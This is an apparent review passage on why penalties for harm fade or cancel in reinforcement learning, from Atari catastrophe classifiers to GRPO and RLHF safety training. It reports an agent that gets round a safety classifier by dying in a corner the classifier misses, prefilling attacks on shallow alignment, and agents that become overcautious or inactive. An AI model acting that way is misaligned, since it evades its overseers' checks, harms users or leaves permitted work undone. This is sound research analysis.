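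An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier had failed. By dying at the right moment, the agent could replay the first level, where points came more easily. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to catch it. That corner looked unlike the rest of the screen, so the classifier presumably didn't recognize the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the classifier, and the death rate then fell by a factor of 20. Any separate memory of harm has this weakness, because it covers only harms that resemble its examples.

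Those examples are also faster to collect early in training. In Pong, the overseer needed about four hours to collect 120 examples, because the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe roughly once every 166 observations. An agent that had already learned caution would attempt one about once every 100,000 observations. By the paper's estimate, collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days.

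Both papers are old by the standards of AI, and they used small networks that played simple games. They show that forgetting can undo a penalty's effect, but not how quickly that would happen during later training of a current language model, which also receives its penalties in a different way.

### Learning punishment apart from reward

Another family of designs gives rewards and punishments separate values. In *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots* (2017), Elfwing and Seymour point out that robots usually have a single controller that treats punishments as negative rewards, whereas some evidence suggests that brains have a separate system for punishment. Their algorithm, MaxPain, splits each reward into a positive and a negative part and learns from each separately:

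$$r^+ = \max(r,0), \qquad r^- = \min(r,0)$$

$$\delta^+ = r^+ + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^+(s',a') - Q^+(s,a)$$

$$\delta^- = r^- + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^-(s',a') - Q^-(s,a)$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows $s$. The error $\delta^+$ updates only the reward value $Q^+$, and $\delta^-$ updates only the punishment value $Q^-$. The agent acts by blending a policy that seeks rewards with one that avoids punishment.

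Because of the "min", the punishment learner values each step as if the agent's next action will be the worst one available. An ordinary Q-learner attaches no penalty to opening a folder if it can then leave the files alone. With a discount factor of 0.9, MaxPain gives the same step a punishment value of −9 whenever the agent could then delete a file for a ten-point penalty. Like the fear radius, this discourages the agent before it reaches the harm.

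The separation also protects the penalty from later rewards, as Mahajan and Seymour emphasize. Suppose deletion has a value of −10, and the agent then discovers that deleting a folder earns 30 points at the next step. Ignoring discounting, a single value would rise to 20, and the designer couldn't tell from it that there was a penalty. With two values, $Q^+$ rises to 30 and $Q^-$ stays at −10. The blended policy may still favor deletion if it gives rewards enough weight. But the designer can inspect the penalty and treat it differently, for instance by setting a lower bound on losses, as *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* mentions.

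Both halves of the agent still learn by prediction error. Once the scoring program has deducted ten points for deletion often enough, $\delta^-$ is zero. If the program then stops penalizing deletion, each new deletion produces a positive $\delta^-$ and moves $Q^-$ back toward zero. Unpunished deletions can therefore erase the punishment value, even though later rewards can't.

Rewards can still weaken what the punishment learner has learned if they are combined with penalties. If a single step earns 30 points and incurs a penalty of 10, a program that adds the two before separating positive from negative records a reward of 20 and a penalty of zero. The punishment learner then starts to lower the penalty it predicts. A robot in a maze largely avoids this problem because it hits walls and reaches goals at different moments. A coding agent would need a scoring program that reports rewards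 and penalties separately.

Most of the later work has been on robots. Mahajan and Seymour describe versions of MaxPain with neural networks that steered a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, through mazes using laser and camera input. Learning early to avoid pain helped it reach its goals later. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) gave the reward learner and the punishment learner separate replay buffers, with a classifier that sorts the robot's experience by how closely it resembles seeking pain rather than seeking the goal. Separate buffers help because a cautious robot has few collisions, which leaves the punishment learner with few examples.

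In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) keep the two sets of values and errors but let the halves influence each other. The goal-seeking policy is penalized for straying from the pain-avoiding one, and the punishment learner uses the goal-seeking policy when estimating future punishment. They tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot that gained five points for reaching the goal and lost half a point for each collision. Over five runs in each of three mazes, the method had a steadier collision rate than the 2024 method and routes of competitive length, but it learned a little more slowly at first. A DQN with a single reward took the longest routes and collided most.

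Joining the halves brought back some of the interference that separation was meant to prevent. In a grid-world test, the goal-seeking policy became overconfident early in training and kept the punishment values from spreading, so the agent took risky shortcuts. Wang and Uchibe largely fixed this by mixing 30% random choice into the policies that the two halves exchange. In the robot version, the halves also share the layers that process camera and laser input, so learning about rewards can still alter the network that the punishment values depend on. The experiments measure collisions during training and evaluation, but they don't directly test forgetting, which would mean letting the robot go a long time without a collision and then checking what it still avoids.

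### An argument from human dishonesty

People seem to get used to their own wrongdoing, and that too might suggest that a penalty should never fade. Engelmann and Fehr (2016), in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, discuss the best-known evidence, an experiment that Neil Garrett and colleagues published the same year. Its 55 participants saw photographs of jars of pennies and advised a partner on how much money each jar held. The partner, who secretly worked for the experimenters, had a poorer view. In some conditions, participants believed they would earn more if the partner guessed too high, and that the partner didn't know this. Each condition lasted 60 trials, with no feedback and no punishment for lying.

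When lying earned the participants money at their partner's expense, they overstated the contents of jars holding £15 to £35 by about £7 on average. Their exaggerations grew over the trials. They also grew when both people stood to gain, but not when lying helped the partner and cost the participant money.

Twenty-five of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. The amygdala, a region that responds to emotional events, reacted less to lies of the same size as the series went on. The signal did not decline simply with time, so boredom is an unlikely explanation. A larger drop in the response per pound of dishonesty from one trial to the next tended to precede a larger increase in the lie that followed (p = 0.02).

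Engelmann and Fehr find this consistent with a blunted emotional response, such as weaker guilt, but consider the link to emotion unproven. They suggest measuring bodily arousal and asking people how they feel about their lies. The brain-scanning result also comes from only 25 people, and independent replications of it are hard to find. Garrett's team ran a follow-up experiment of the same size without scanning, in which selfish lies again grew and lies that helped only the partner did not.

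Even if the result is right, it gives little support to the argument from forgetting. A neural network forgets a penalty because it no longer encounters the harm, whereas these participants kept lying. Their declining response looks more like habituation, which ordinary artificial agents don't undergo. Ordinary learning might also explain it. Someone who expects a lie to have bad consequences and sees none has reason to worry less about the next lie. A coding agent with a broken monitor would learn in the same way. To prevent that, a designer would need a memory of the penalty that persists despite repeated evidence that deletion goes unpunished. MaxPain doesn't provide one, and intrinsic fear only partly does.

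### Whether replay would be enough

Opponents of an exemption can reply that forgetting can be prevented without a lasting penalty. If a network forgets harms because examples of them have become rare, its designer can save the old examples and keep training on them.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) split the replay buffer into safe and unsafe parts and sample equally from both. If 1,000 of a million stored steps are unsafe, an ordinary batch of 512 has only about a 40% chance of containing any. With the split buffer, every batch contains 256. Xu and colleagues then reweight the samples to correct for the imbalance. If the correction is complete, unsafe steps have no more influence on average than before, but they appear in every batch.

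Xu and colleagues compared several learners on five simulated control tasks. One ordinary learner kept causing catastrophes after its performance had leveled off, much as in the earlier studies. A version of Saunders and colleagues' system with the split buffer added caused significantly fewer. Xu and colleagues credit the buffer, but this learner also had a classifier that blocked dangerous actions, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

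Wang and Uchibe isolated the effect of separate buffers in a grid world. Agents with separate buffers for reward and punishment learned faster and collided less than agents with one shared buffer, and their punishment values mapped the dangerous areas more clearly. But these agents stored their values in tables, which aren't prone to this kind of forgetting, so the separate buffers must have helped in some other way, probably by spreading the effect of each collision through the punishment values more quickly.

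In the most direct test of replay, Lipton and colleagues trained a DQN with extra samples of catastrophic states and found no improvement over the plain version. They concluded that a learner seems to need the wider danger zone. This may be because the record of a catastrophe covers only the final step, so the network still has to learn the value of the steps that led up to it. Replaying the whole sequence might work better, and a single negative result on toy problems doesn't rule that out.

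Intrinsic fear also depends on replay, because the fear model would forget old catastrophes if it stopped training on them. Both sides would store examples of harm permanently, but they disagree about which network to train on them. Replay in the main network is meant to preserve the original penalty, so the agent still loses ten points for deletion and none for harmless work in the same folder. A separate fear model also subtracts points when the agent comes close to causing harm, which warns it earlier but can discourage harmless work nearby.

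## How penalties cancel out in language-model training

During language-model training, a penalty can lose its effect while the model is still doing harm, whereas forgetting sets in after an agent has stopped doing harm. The penalty loses its effect when all the model's attempts at a task are equally harmful. This can also happen within a single response, once the opening words have determined how harmful the rest will be.

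### When every rollout does the same harm

Much of today's training is group-relative: the trainer samples several rollouts of the same task and compares their scores. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call it the dominant way to fine-tune language models without a learned critic. It gives rollout $i$ the advantage

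$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's score, $\bar r$ is the average score of the group and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average. The same advantage applies to every token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes) in the rollout.

When every rollout deletes the user's files, as in the earlier example, the penalty cancels out. If the rollouts' rewards are otherwise equal, every advantage is zero. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, justifies leaving such tasks out of training on this basis. GRPO usually has a second term that pulls the model toward an earlier version of itself. That term still affects training when every advantage is zero, but it carries no information about harm.

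The result is worse if some rollouts finish the job and others don't. The advantages then depend only on which ones finished, so the agent learns to repeat the successful rollouts, including their deletions.

How often this happens depends on the violation rate $v$, the probability that a single rollout does the harm. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ independent rollouts contains both safe and unsafe ones:

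$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - v^G - (1-v)^G$$

The term $v^G$ is the share of groups in which every rollout contains the harmful action. With eight rollouts per group and a violation rate of 90%, it is $0.9^8$, or 43%.

| Violation rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Larger groups solve the problem when the agent commits a harm nine times in ten, but help little when it does so almost every time.

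Even in a mixed group, the penalty weakens as the harm becomes more common. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts in the group that do the harm. If the penalty is the only difference between the scores, each harmful rollout has an advantage of

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

If one of eight rollouts deletes files, that deletion gets −2.65. If seven do, each deletion gets only −0.38, and most of the learning comes from the one rollout that left the files alone, which gets +2.65. A designer can't make up for this weakening by choosing a larger penalty, because a penalty a hundred times larger makes both the gap and the spread a hundred times larger, and the size cancels out.

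### What the group average really costs

The earlier proof about baselines doesn't quite apply to a group average, because the average includes the score of the rollout being judged. But the difference is small and easy to calculate.

Leave out the division by $s$ for now, and write $\psi_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of rollout $i$. The trainer's estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\psi_i$$

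Since $r_i$ makes up one part in $G$ of the average, the advantage can be split into the rollout's own score and everyone else's:

$$r_i - \bar r = \left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right) r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

The other scores don't depend on what happened in rollout $i$, so they act as an ordinary baseline and average to zero. That leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)\nabla J$$

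With eight rollouts, the average push is seven eighths of its full strength, and raising the learning rate by a seventh restores the rest. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds the same factor in a related quantity, the variance of the advantages.

The main problem is wasted samples. For the earlier agent that deletes the folder 99% of the time, the group average weakens the average push only slightly, from about −0.07 to −0.06. But 92% of the groups contribute nothing, while a group with exactly one workaround contributes −0.77. Only about one group in thirteen is mixed, so the agent needs roughly 100 rollouts for each useful comparison.

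That may be acceptable in a simulator that is inexpensive to run. It is much less so for agents that learn from expensive real interactions, such as phone calls to a bank, which are the focus of *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026). In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a chain of file operations, training on the final outcome alone gave no signal in 65% of updates because every rollout had failed. Li and Shi also tried DAPO, a version of GRPO that discards groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward and samples again. It still had no signal in 54% of updates and generated 5.6 times as many episodes as it used.

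*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models performed worse at points in training when the share of problems they failed in every rollout was larger (a correlation of −0.86). This fits the idea that models learn less when all rollouts in a group get the same reward, but a weak model will fail more problems anyway, so the correlation can't show how much of the worse performance comes from the missing training signal.

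Discarding uniform groups makes more sense for mathematics than for harmful actions. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* points out that GRPO concentrates on problems the model sometimes solves, which gives it a natural curriculum. But if an agent deletes files every time it attempts a certain job, discarding uniform groups removes the job on which it most needs correction. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several methods that keep uniform groups. One of them, RL-ZVP, gives these groups nonzero advantages based on how uncertain the model was about each token.

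Dividing by the spread causes a different problem, because it makes the strength of each signal depend on everything else that varies in the group. Suppose one rollout in eight incurs a penalty of 1,000 points and the other seven differ by one point for the quality of their work. The spread is about 331, so the one-point difference shrinks to about 0.003 and the agent learns almost nothing about quality. Since the spread also changes from group to group, the average gradient is no longer a fixed fraction of the original.

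### Inside a single response

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, according to a 2025 study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. An attacker can exploit this by prefilling, which means writing the opening of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that this weakness follows from the training objective itself. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on scores that stand in for human judgments.)

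Young assumes a function that gives each complete response $y$ a harm score between 0 and 1. Let $h_t$ be the harm expected after the first $t$ tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. Each new token changes this expectation by

$$\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

and the final harm is the initial expectation plus all the changes:

$$\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_t \Delta_t$$

Each $\Delta_t$ is a prediction error about harm. Its average is zero at every step, because otherwise the previous expectation would have been wrong. (Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.)

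Suppose a user makes a dangerous request and the model is equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "Sorry". The answer has a 90% chance of being harmful after "Sure" and a 10% chance after "Sorry", so the first token moves the expected harm from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, a change of 0.4 either way. Suppose also that the second token determines whether the answer is harmful. Young measures how much each position matters by its harm information, the average of $\Delta_t^2$, where $\Delta_t$ is the change in expected harm. The harm information is 0.16 for the first token, 0.09 for the second and zero for the rest, which adds up to 0.25, the total variance of an outcome that is harmful half the time.

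The gradient divides among the tokens in a similar way:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token $y_t$ after the tokens before it. The covariance measures how much the choice of token and the expected harm vary together. To derive the formula, Young multiplies the sum of prediction errors by the gradient at each position. Errors from earlier tokens are already fixed when the model chooses token $t$, so they act as a baseline and their contribution averages to zero. Errors from later tokens also contribute zero on average, because they can't be predicted from token $t$ or the tokens before it, so only $\Delta_t$ remains.

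So if every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, that position receives no signal. This is always true after what Young calls the harm horizon, the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens determine the harm score. The signal can also be weak before the horizon, since its size is at most proportional to the square root of the harm information.

Suppose a scoring program gives the coding agent the full penalty for deleting even one of the user's files. Once the agent has deleted one, its score is the same whether it stops and warns the user, restores the file from a backup, or deletes everything else, so it can't learn from the penalty which of these to do. Taking more samples or removing the baseline wouldn't help. A program that counted the files lost for good would move the horizon later, so the horizon depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model.

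Young's proofs of the decomposition, the covariance formula and the absence of any signal past the horizon hold for any fixed harm score that depends only on the response. It is less certain how well these results describe real models. A language model gives every token some probability, so a strict horizon exists only if every possible continuation would get the same harm score. An answer that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal, so the signal after the opening will usually be small but seldom exactly zero.

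The claim that later tokens keep their original behavior also assumes a weak penalty and separate parameters for each position in the response. Real language models share parameters across positions. In an appendix, Young shows that later tokens then do change, but that the changes don't covary with harm. This must be true, because harm is constant past the horizon and nothing covaries with a constant. The result doesn't establish whether the model has become more likely to stop partway through a harmful answer. Young predicts that it hasn't, but the paper has no experiments.

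### Training a model to recover

Young's proposed remedy is a recovery penalty. The trainer starts the model partway through harmful responses and penalizes it at each position for failing to produce a recovery token, such as "Sorry". In full, the model minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}(1-p_t)\Big] + D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of a recovery token at position $t$ and $Q$ is the collection of harmful openings. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ apply to harm and to failed recovery, and $\gamma$ makes later positions count less. The last term penalizes the model for straying from its original behavior.

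Past the harm horizon, the best response for a given opening multiplies the original odds of recovery by $e^{\mu\gamma^{t-1}}$. If the model would originally recover 1% of the time, a penalty of $\mu = 5$ raises that to 60% when later positions count in full ($\gamma = 1$). If $\gamma$ is 0.9, recovery at the twentieth token rises only to about 2%. If the original chance is one in 10,000, the same penalty raises it to just 1.5%, even at full weight. Young notes that the penalty may have to be impractically large deep inside harmful responses, and that an abrupt refusal can be worse than finishing an answer with some context. A model might also learn to write "Sorry" and then continue the harmful answer.

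The recovery penalty resembles the danger buffer in intrinsic fear. Like an ordinary penalty, it has less effect on training as recovery becomes nearly certain. But the harmful openings come from $Q$, so the model keeps training on them long after it has stopped writing such openings itself.

### Measuring harm on its own scale

Girgis and colleagues look for a way to make constrained learning work with GRPO. A natural way is to multiply each rollout's harm by the adjustable weight, called the multiplier, subtract the result from the reward, and pass the total to GRPO. They prove that the division by the group's spread then distorts the weights. If $\sigma_C$ is the spread of harm within the group and $\sigma_S$ the spread of the combined score, a multiplier of $\lambda$ acts as though it were

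$$\tilde\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}$$

Suppose reward and harm have equal weights, the reward has a spread of 1, and each rollout either does the harm or doesn't. Harm counts half as much as reward when half the rollouts do it, but only a third as much when seven in eight do, so the penalty loses influence as the harm becomes the norm.

Their version, Constrained GRPO, normalizes reward and harm separately before combining them:

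$$A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda_C\,\frac{C_i-\bar C}{\sigma_C}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $C_i$ is its harm. The weights now have the effect their values suggest, however common the harm is.

Girgis and colleagues tested this on a three-billion-parameter model that plans routes for a simulated car. They set a target of 99% compliance with each of three rules, which covered collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. On real scenes, the model stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time with separate normalization and 88.7% without it. Its overall score was also higher with separate normalization, at 0.774 compared with 0.743, although it made less progress along its route. Without separate normalization, the weight on the drivable-area rule climbed almost to its maximum, and compliance still fell short of the target.

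The distortion can also make a penalty too strong. In a small grid world with patches of lava and a limited battery, Girgis and colleagues allowed the agent a violation rate of 1% for each hazard. With the combined score, the agent cut both rates almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Its learning was also less stable. Separate normalization let the agent use the 1% allowance.

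Girgis and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, in which any serious violation reduced the whole driving score to zero. The model trained with GRPO on this score fell from 0.651 to 0.612. They attribute the drop to the loss of signal whenever a rollout breaks a rule. If all the rollouts in a group break one, they all score zero, and the model can't learn which was the least bad.

Constrained GRPO scales harm better, but the penalty still disappears when every rollout in a group does the same harm. Each $C_i$ then equals the group average, so the harm term is zero whatever the multiplier. The multiplier will keep rising, which gives the harm term more weight in the next group whose rollouts differ in harm. But Girgis and colleagues make the weights add up to one, which limits that increase.

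### Taking the penalty out of the comparison

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, keep the penalty out of the group comparison. They train language models to talk with people who have dementia, using a simulated patient. Their method, T²-GRPO, samples ten dialogues for each scenario and ranks them on quality of care and on how the patient's distress and resistance change from turn to turn. A separate judge flags any dialogue with a serious safety violation, such as agreeing that the patient should take a second dose of medicine.

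A dialogue without a violation keeps its ranking-based advantage, which lies between −5 and 5. A dialogue with a violation gets −16 at every turn, whatever its other qualities. Song and colleagues call this a veto. The table compares the −16 with the advantage that harm would contribute if the trainer normalized it separately.

| Violations among ten dialogues | Separate normalization | Veto |
|---|---|---|
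| 1 | −3 | −16 |
| 5 | −1 | −16 |
| 9 | −0.33 | −16 |
| 10 | 0 | −16 |

This is a lasting penalty in the full sense, since it stays the same however common the violation becomes.

The experiments compared T²-GRPO with GDPO, which normalizes each score separately. GDPO had violations in 7.6% of test dialogues and a care quality of 0.74 out of 1. Adding the veto cut violations to 2.8%, while care quality fell slightly to 0.72. Without the veto, the other parts of T²-GRPO raised care quality to 0.82 but left violations at 6.8%. The full method had violations in 2.1% of dialogues and a care quality of 0.82. The judge that scored these results came from a different model family than the one used in training.

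These figures are good evidence for the veto but weak evidence that its persistence matters. The model began this stage with a violation rate of about 14%. If every scenario carried the same risk, all ten dialogues in a group would contain a violation in about three groups per billion. Some scenarios are surely riskier than others, but such groups were probably still rare. The improvement more likely came from the size of the penalty and from no longer letting good care make up for a violation. Song and colleagues point out that under GDPO, a dialogue with a violation could still have a positive advantage if its other scores were high enough.

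A constant negative advantage also gives the model little information about what to do instead. If all ten dialogues contain a violation, training makes all ten less probable, and the probability may shift to better answers or to nonsense. To limit the damage, Song and colleagues stop lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by about 20% in a single update, and they pull the model toward a version trained on examples of good care. Care quality fell slightly with the veto alone, which suggests that a model needs other feedback to find a good alternative.

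*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) applies the same idea outside language models, to a controller for a hybrid engine that must finish each trip with the right battery charge. After normalizing the advantages, the method subtracts a penalty for missing the target, and it increases the penalty's weight while too many trips miss. The controller met the target on 75.4% of trips, compared with 27.4% for a standard constrained learner.

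### Penalizing single actions

Li and Shi change which tokens receive the penalty. Their method, RLVP, keeps the usual reward for the final outcome and adds a program that checks each action against fixed rules. When the coding agent runs a destructive command, the penalty applies only to the tokens of that command. The agent can also earn a small credit for following a rule, such as reading a file before changing it. RLVP normalizes these penalties and credits separately from the outcome reward.

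This helps in groups where every rollout fails. Suppose four attempts to fix a bug all fail the final test, but one of them deletes a directory and another runs the tests first. Their outcomes are identical, so ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal, while RLVP can still provide one from the difference in their actions. Li and Shi tried this with a model that was too weak to fix any of the bugs it was given. When trained on outcomes alone, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the added rules, two runs reached 6.5 and 11.4. Part of this rise is expected because the credits reward some of the same actions, but the penalized actions also became less common.

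The strongest result on harm for RLVP comes from TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out with shell commands. Over five runs, a model with four billion parameters committed 3.71 violations per episode when trained on outcomes alone and 0.66 with RLVP. With RLVP, it also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of four, so it hadn't become safer by doing less. The success rate was about 10% in both cases, so it is unclear whether a capable model, which might gain something from a destructive shortcut, would improve as much.

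Li and Shi say the added signal works only when rollouts in the same group differ. They expect most penalties to meet this condition early in training, when some rollouts take the bad action and others don't. If every rollout deletes the same directory at the same step, the penalties again cancel out. RLVP therefore makes penalties more precise and useful in more groups, but doesn't prevent cancellation in every case.

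Training can also go wrong when a penalty becomes the main signal. In a theorem-proving task, Li and Shi penalized a model for each failed step in a proof and gave it no reward for success. Its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs, because the easiest way to avoid failed steps is to attempt none. They call this the inaction trap. When they added a credit for progress, one run recovered fully, but the other two still collapsed.

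A poorly chosen rule can lead to the same trap. In a test based on airline customer service, one general rule required the agent to confirm before making a risky change. Within a few updates, the agent learned to comply by making no risky changes at all. Rules that matched the task, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this collapse when the trainers phased them out early, but they did no better than training on the outcome alone.

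The quality of the monitor matters too. In a customer-service task, Li and Shi replaced the fixed rules with a copy of the model, which judged the agent's actions. This judge caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. Agents trained on its penalties committed 0.94 violations per episode and never completed the task. Agents trained with the fixed rules committed 0.38 violations per episode and completed the task 33% of the time. There were only three runs, and the results varied so much that the 33% probably reflects one successful run and two failed ones.

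Finally, Li and Shi fade out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably follows the rules. On the chain of file operations, keeping them at full strength made the agent's episodes long and overcautious and lowered its final success. In theorem proving, fading made no clear difference, but the added signal there was mainly a credit for real progress, which the agent had no reason to overdo.

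A fading penalty, unlike a lasting one, relies on the agent's policy to preserve what the agent learned from it, just as opponents of an exemption expect. The studies of forgetting in game-playing agents suggest that this becomes risky if training continues on other tasks. Li and Shi measured how well their agents followed the rules by the end of training, which can't show how long the habit would last after the penalty was gone.

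## Weighting bad surprises more heavily: risk-sensitive learning

An agent can keep doing harm even though its values are correct on average. The coding agent that couldn't tell the user's folders from temporary ones kept deleting folders because it correctly valued deletion at two points on average, compared with one point for working around a folder.

Risk-sensitive learning keeps the prediction error but gives worse outcomes more weight in the agent's value estimates. The agent still learns to predict penalties as it does other outcomes, but the extra weight is meant to keep it cautious about harms that might or might not happen.

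### Two learning rates

The simplest way to do this, which Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier published in 2002, uses one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones:

$$V \leftarrow \begin{cases} V + \eta^{+}\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ V + \eta^{-}\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a ten-point penalty follows an action 10% of the time, and nothing happens otherwise. The value $V$ stays between −10 and 0, so the penalty is always a bad surprise and its absence a good one. $V$ stops drifting when the two pushes cancel on average:

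$$0.1\,\eta^{-}(-10 - V) + 0.9\,\eta^{+}(0 - V) = 0$$

Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = -10 \cdot \frac{0.1\,\eta^{-}}{0.1\,\eta^{-} + 0.9\,\eta^{+}}$$

With equal rates, the value settles at −1, the true average. If the rate for bad surprises is three times the rate for good ones, it settles at −2.5. An ordinary learner would reach the same value if the penalty came 25% of the time. In general, the agent acts as though the odds of the penalty were multiplied by the ratio of the two rates, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9.

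This agent's average error never reaches zero. At a predicted value of −2.5, nine outcomes in ten are 2.5 points better than that and one is 7.5 points worse, so the average outcome is 1.5 points better than predicted. The good surprises never stop, but they carry too little weight to raise the value.

If the agent that can't tell the folders apart learns three times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones, the value it assigns to deleting falls from 2 to about −0.3. It now prefers to work around the folder, and under softmax at a temperature of 1 it deletes in 22% of jobs instead of 73%. Any ratio of the two learning rates above about 1.7 would reverse its preference.

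### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, ignores the better outcomes altogether and averages only the worst ones. A designer chooses the fraction $\alpha$ that counts. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a form that works when there are only a few possible outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_\nu \Big\{ \nu - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\nu - G,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

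$G$ is the total reward, and $\nu$ is a trial cutoff that is varied to find the highest result. With a 10% risk of the ten-point penalty and $\alpha = 0.1$, a cutoff of zero gives $0 - 10 \times 1 = -10$, and no other cutoff gives a higher result. This is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, all of which are penalties. At $\alpha = 0.2$, half of the worst fifth of outcomes are penalties, so the result is −5. At $\alpha = 1$, the result is the ordinary average, −1.

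To use CVaR, an agent has to learn the distribution of its outcomes, or at least the lower end of it, which takes more computation than learning an average. Mahajan and Seymour still consider it plausible that brains do this, because some recordings suggest that dopamine neurons represent a range of possible rewards.

CVaR can also make an agent abandon its own plans. In an example by Gagne and Dayan, an agent has a 90% chance of winning 2 points and a 10% chance of facing a second decision, where it can accept zero or take a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 2. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are those that reach the second decision. The gamble averages 0.7 points, which beats zero, so the agent plans to take it. Once it reaches that decision, it considers only the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes, a loss of 2 points, so it accepts zero instead.

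One remedy is to adjust $\alpha$ so that the agent keeps to the risk it accepted at the start. In the example, $\alpha$ would rise to 1 at the second decision, because the bad luck that the first calculation allowed for has already happened. Another remedy is nested CVaR, which calculates the CVaR at each step from the CVaR values of the next step, using the same $\alpha$ throughout. This keeps the agent consistent, but its caution compounds from step to step. If the coding agent would delete a folder only after three separate one-in-ten accidents, the chance of deletion is one in a thousand, yet an agent using nested CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ acts as if deletion were certain. Gagne and Dayan construct a case where such an agent accepts a sure loss of four points to avoid a very remote chance of losing five.

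### Pessimism about later choices

An agent may also be unsure of what it will do next. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action at the next step, while the punishment learner in MaxPain assumes the worst. Pessimistic Q-learning mixes the two:

$$V(s') = (1-w)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + w \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly the agent expects the worst. Suppose that after opening a folder, the agent can either delete the files for a ten-point penalty or leave them alone with no penalty. Under ordinary Q-learning, opening the folder has a value of zero. With $w = 0.25$ and no discounting, its value is −2.5. If the agent could also have turned back one step earlier, the value at that step is a quarter of −2.5, or about −0.6. The penalty therefore lowers the value of earlier steps too, but by less the further back they are.

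*Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* (Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw, 2020) uses this rule as a model of anxiety. Its simulated agent always picks the action that looks best now but wrongly expects to choose badly later. The agent moved through a grid with one rewarding square and one harmful square. Without pessimism, every square except the harmful one had a positive value, even those right beside it. When the best and worst actions counted equally, negative values spread outward from the harmful square. With greater pessimism, the agent's path stayed further from that square.

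The model also fits behavior in a laboratory game in which people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. Anxious people tend to cash out earlier, and so does the pessimistic agent, because its estimates assume that it may not stop in time.

The model also predicts that anxiety matters only when there is a later chance to avoid the harm. Zorowitz and colleagues cite a predator game in which more anxious people fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones, which attacked at once and left no later decision to make. That result supports the model, but other studies have linked anxiety to differences in learning even in one-step tasks, which the model does not explain.

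The same pessimism can keep an artificial agent from doing useful work. Suppose the folder also contains a harmless job worth two points. With $w = 0.25$, opening the folder has a value of $0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 10 = -1$, so the agent leaves the job undone, even though it would have chosen the harmless job after opening the folder.

### When the penalty is certain

None of these methods changes the value of an action that always brings the penalty and ends the job. With two learning rates, the term for good surprises drops out and the rates cancel. With CVaR, the worst tenth of outcomes is the same as every other tenth. Pessimistic Q-learning changes only what the agent expects after the action, and this action ends the job. The table shows how the first two methods approach this limit.

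| Chance of a ten-point penalty | Equal rates | Threefold rate for bad surprises | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | −0.29 | −1 |
| 10% | −1 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 50% | −5 | −7.5 | −10 |
| 90% | −9 | −9.64 | −10 |
| 100% | −10 | −10 | −10 |

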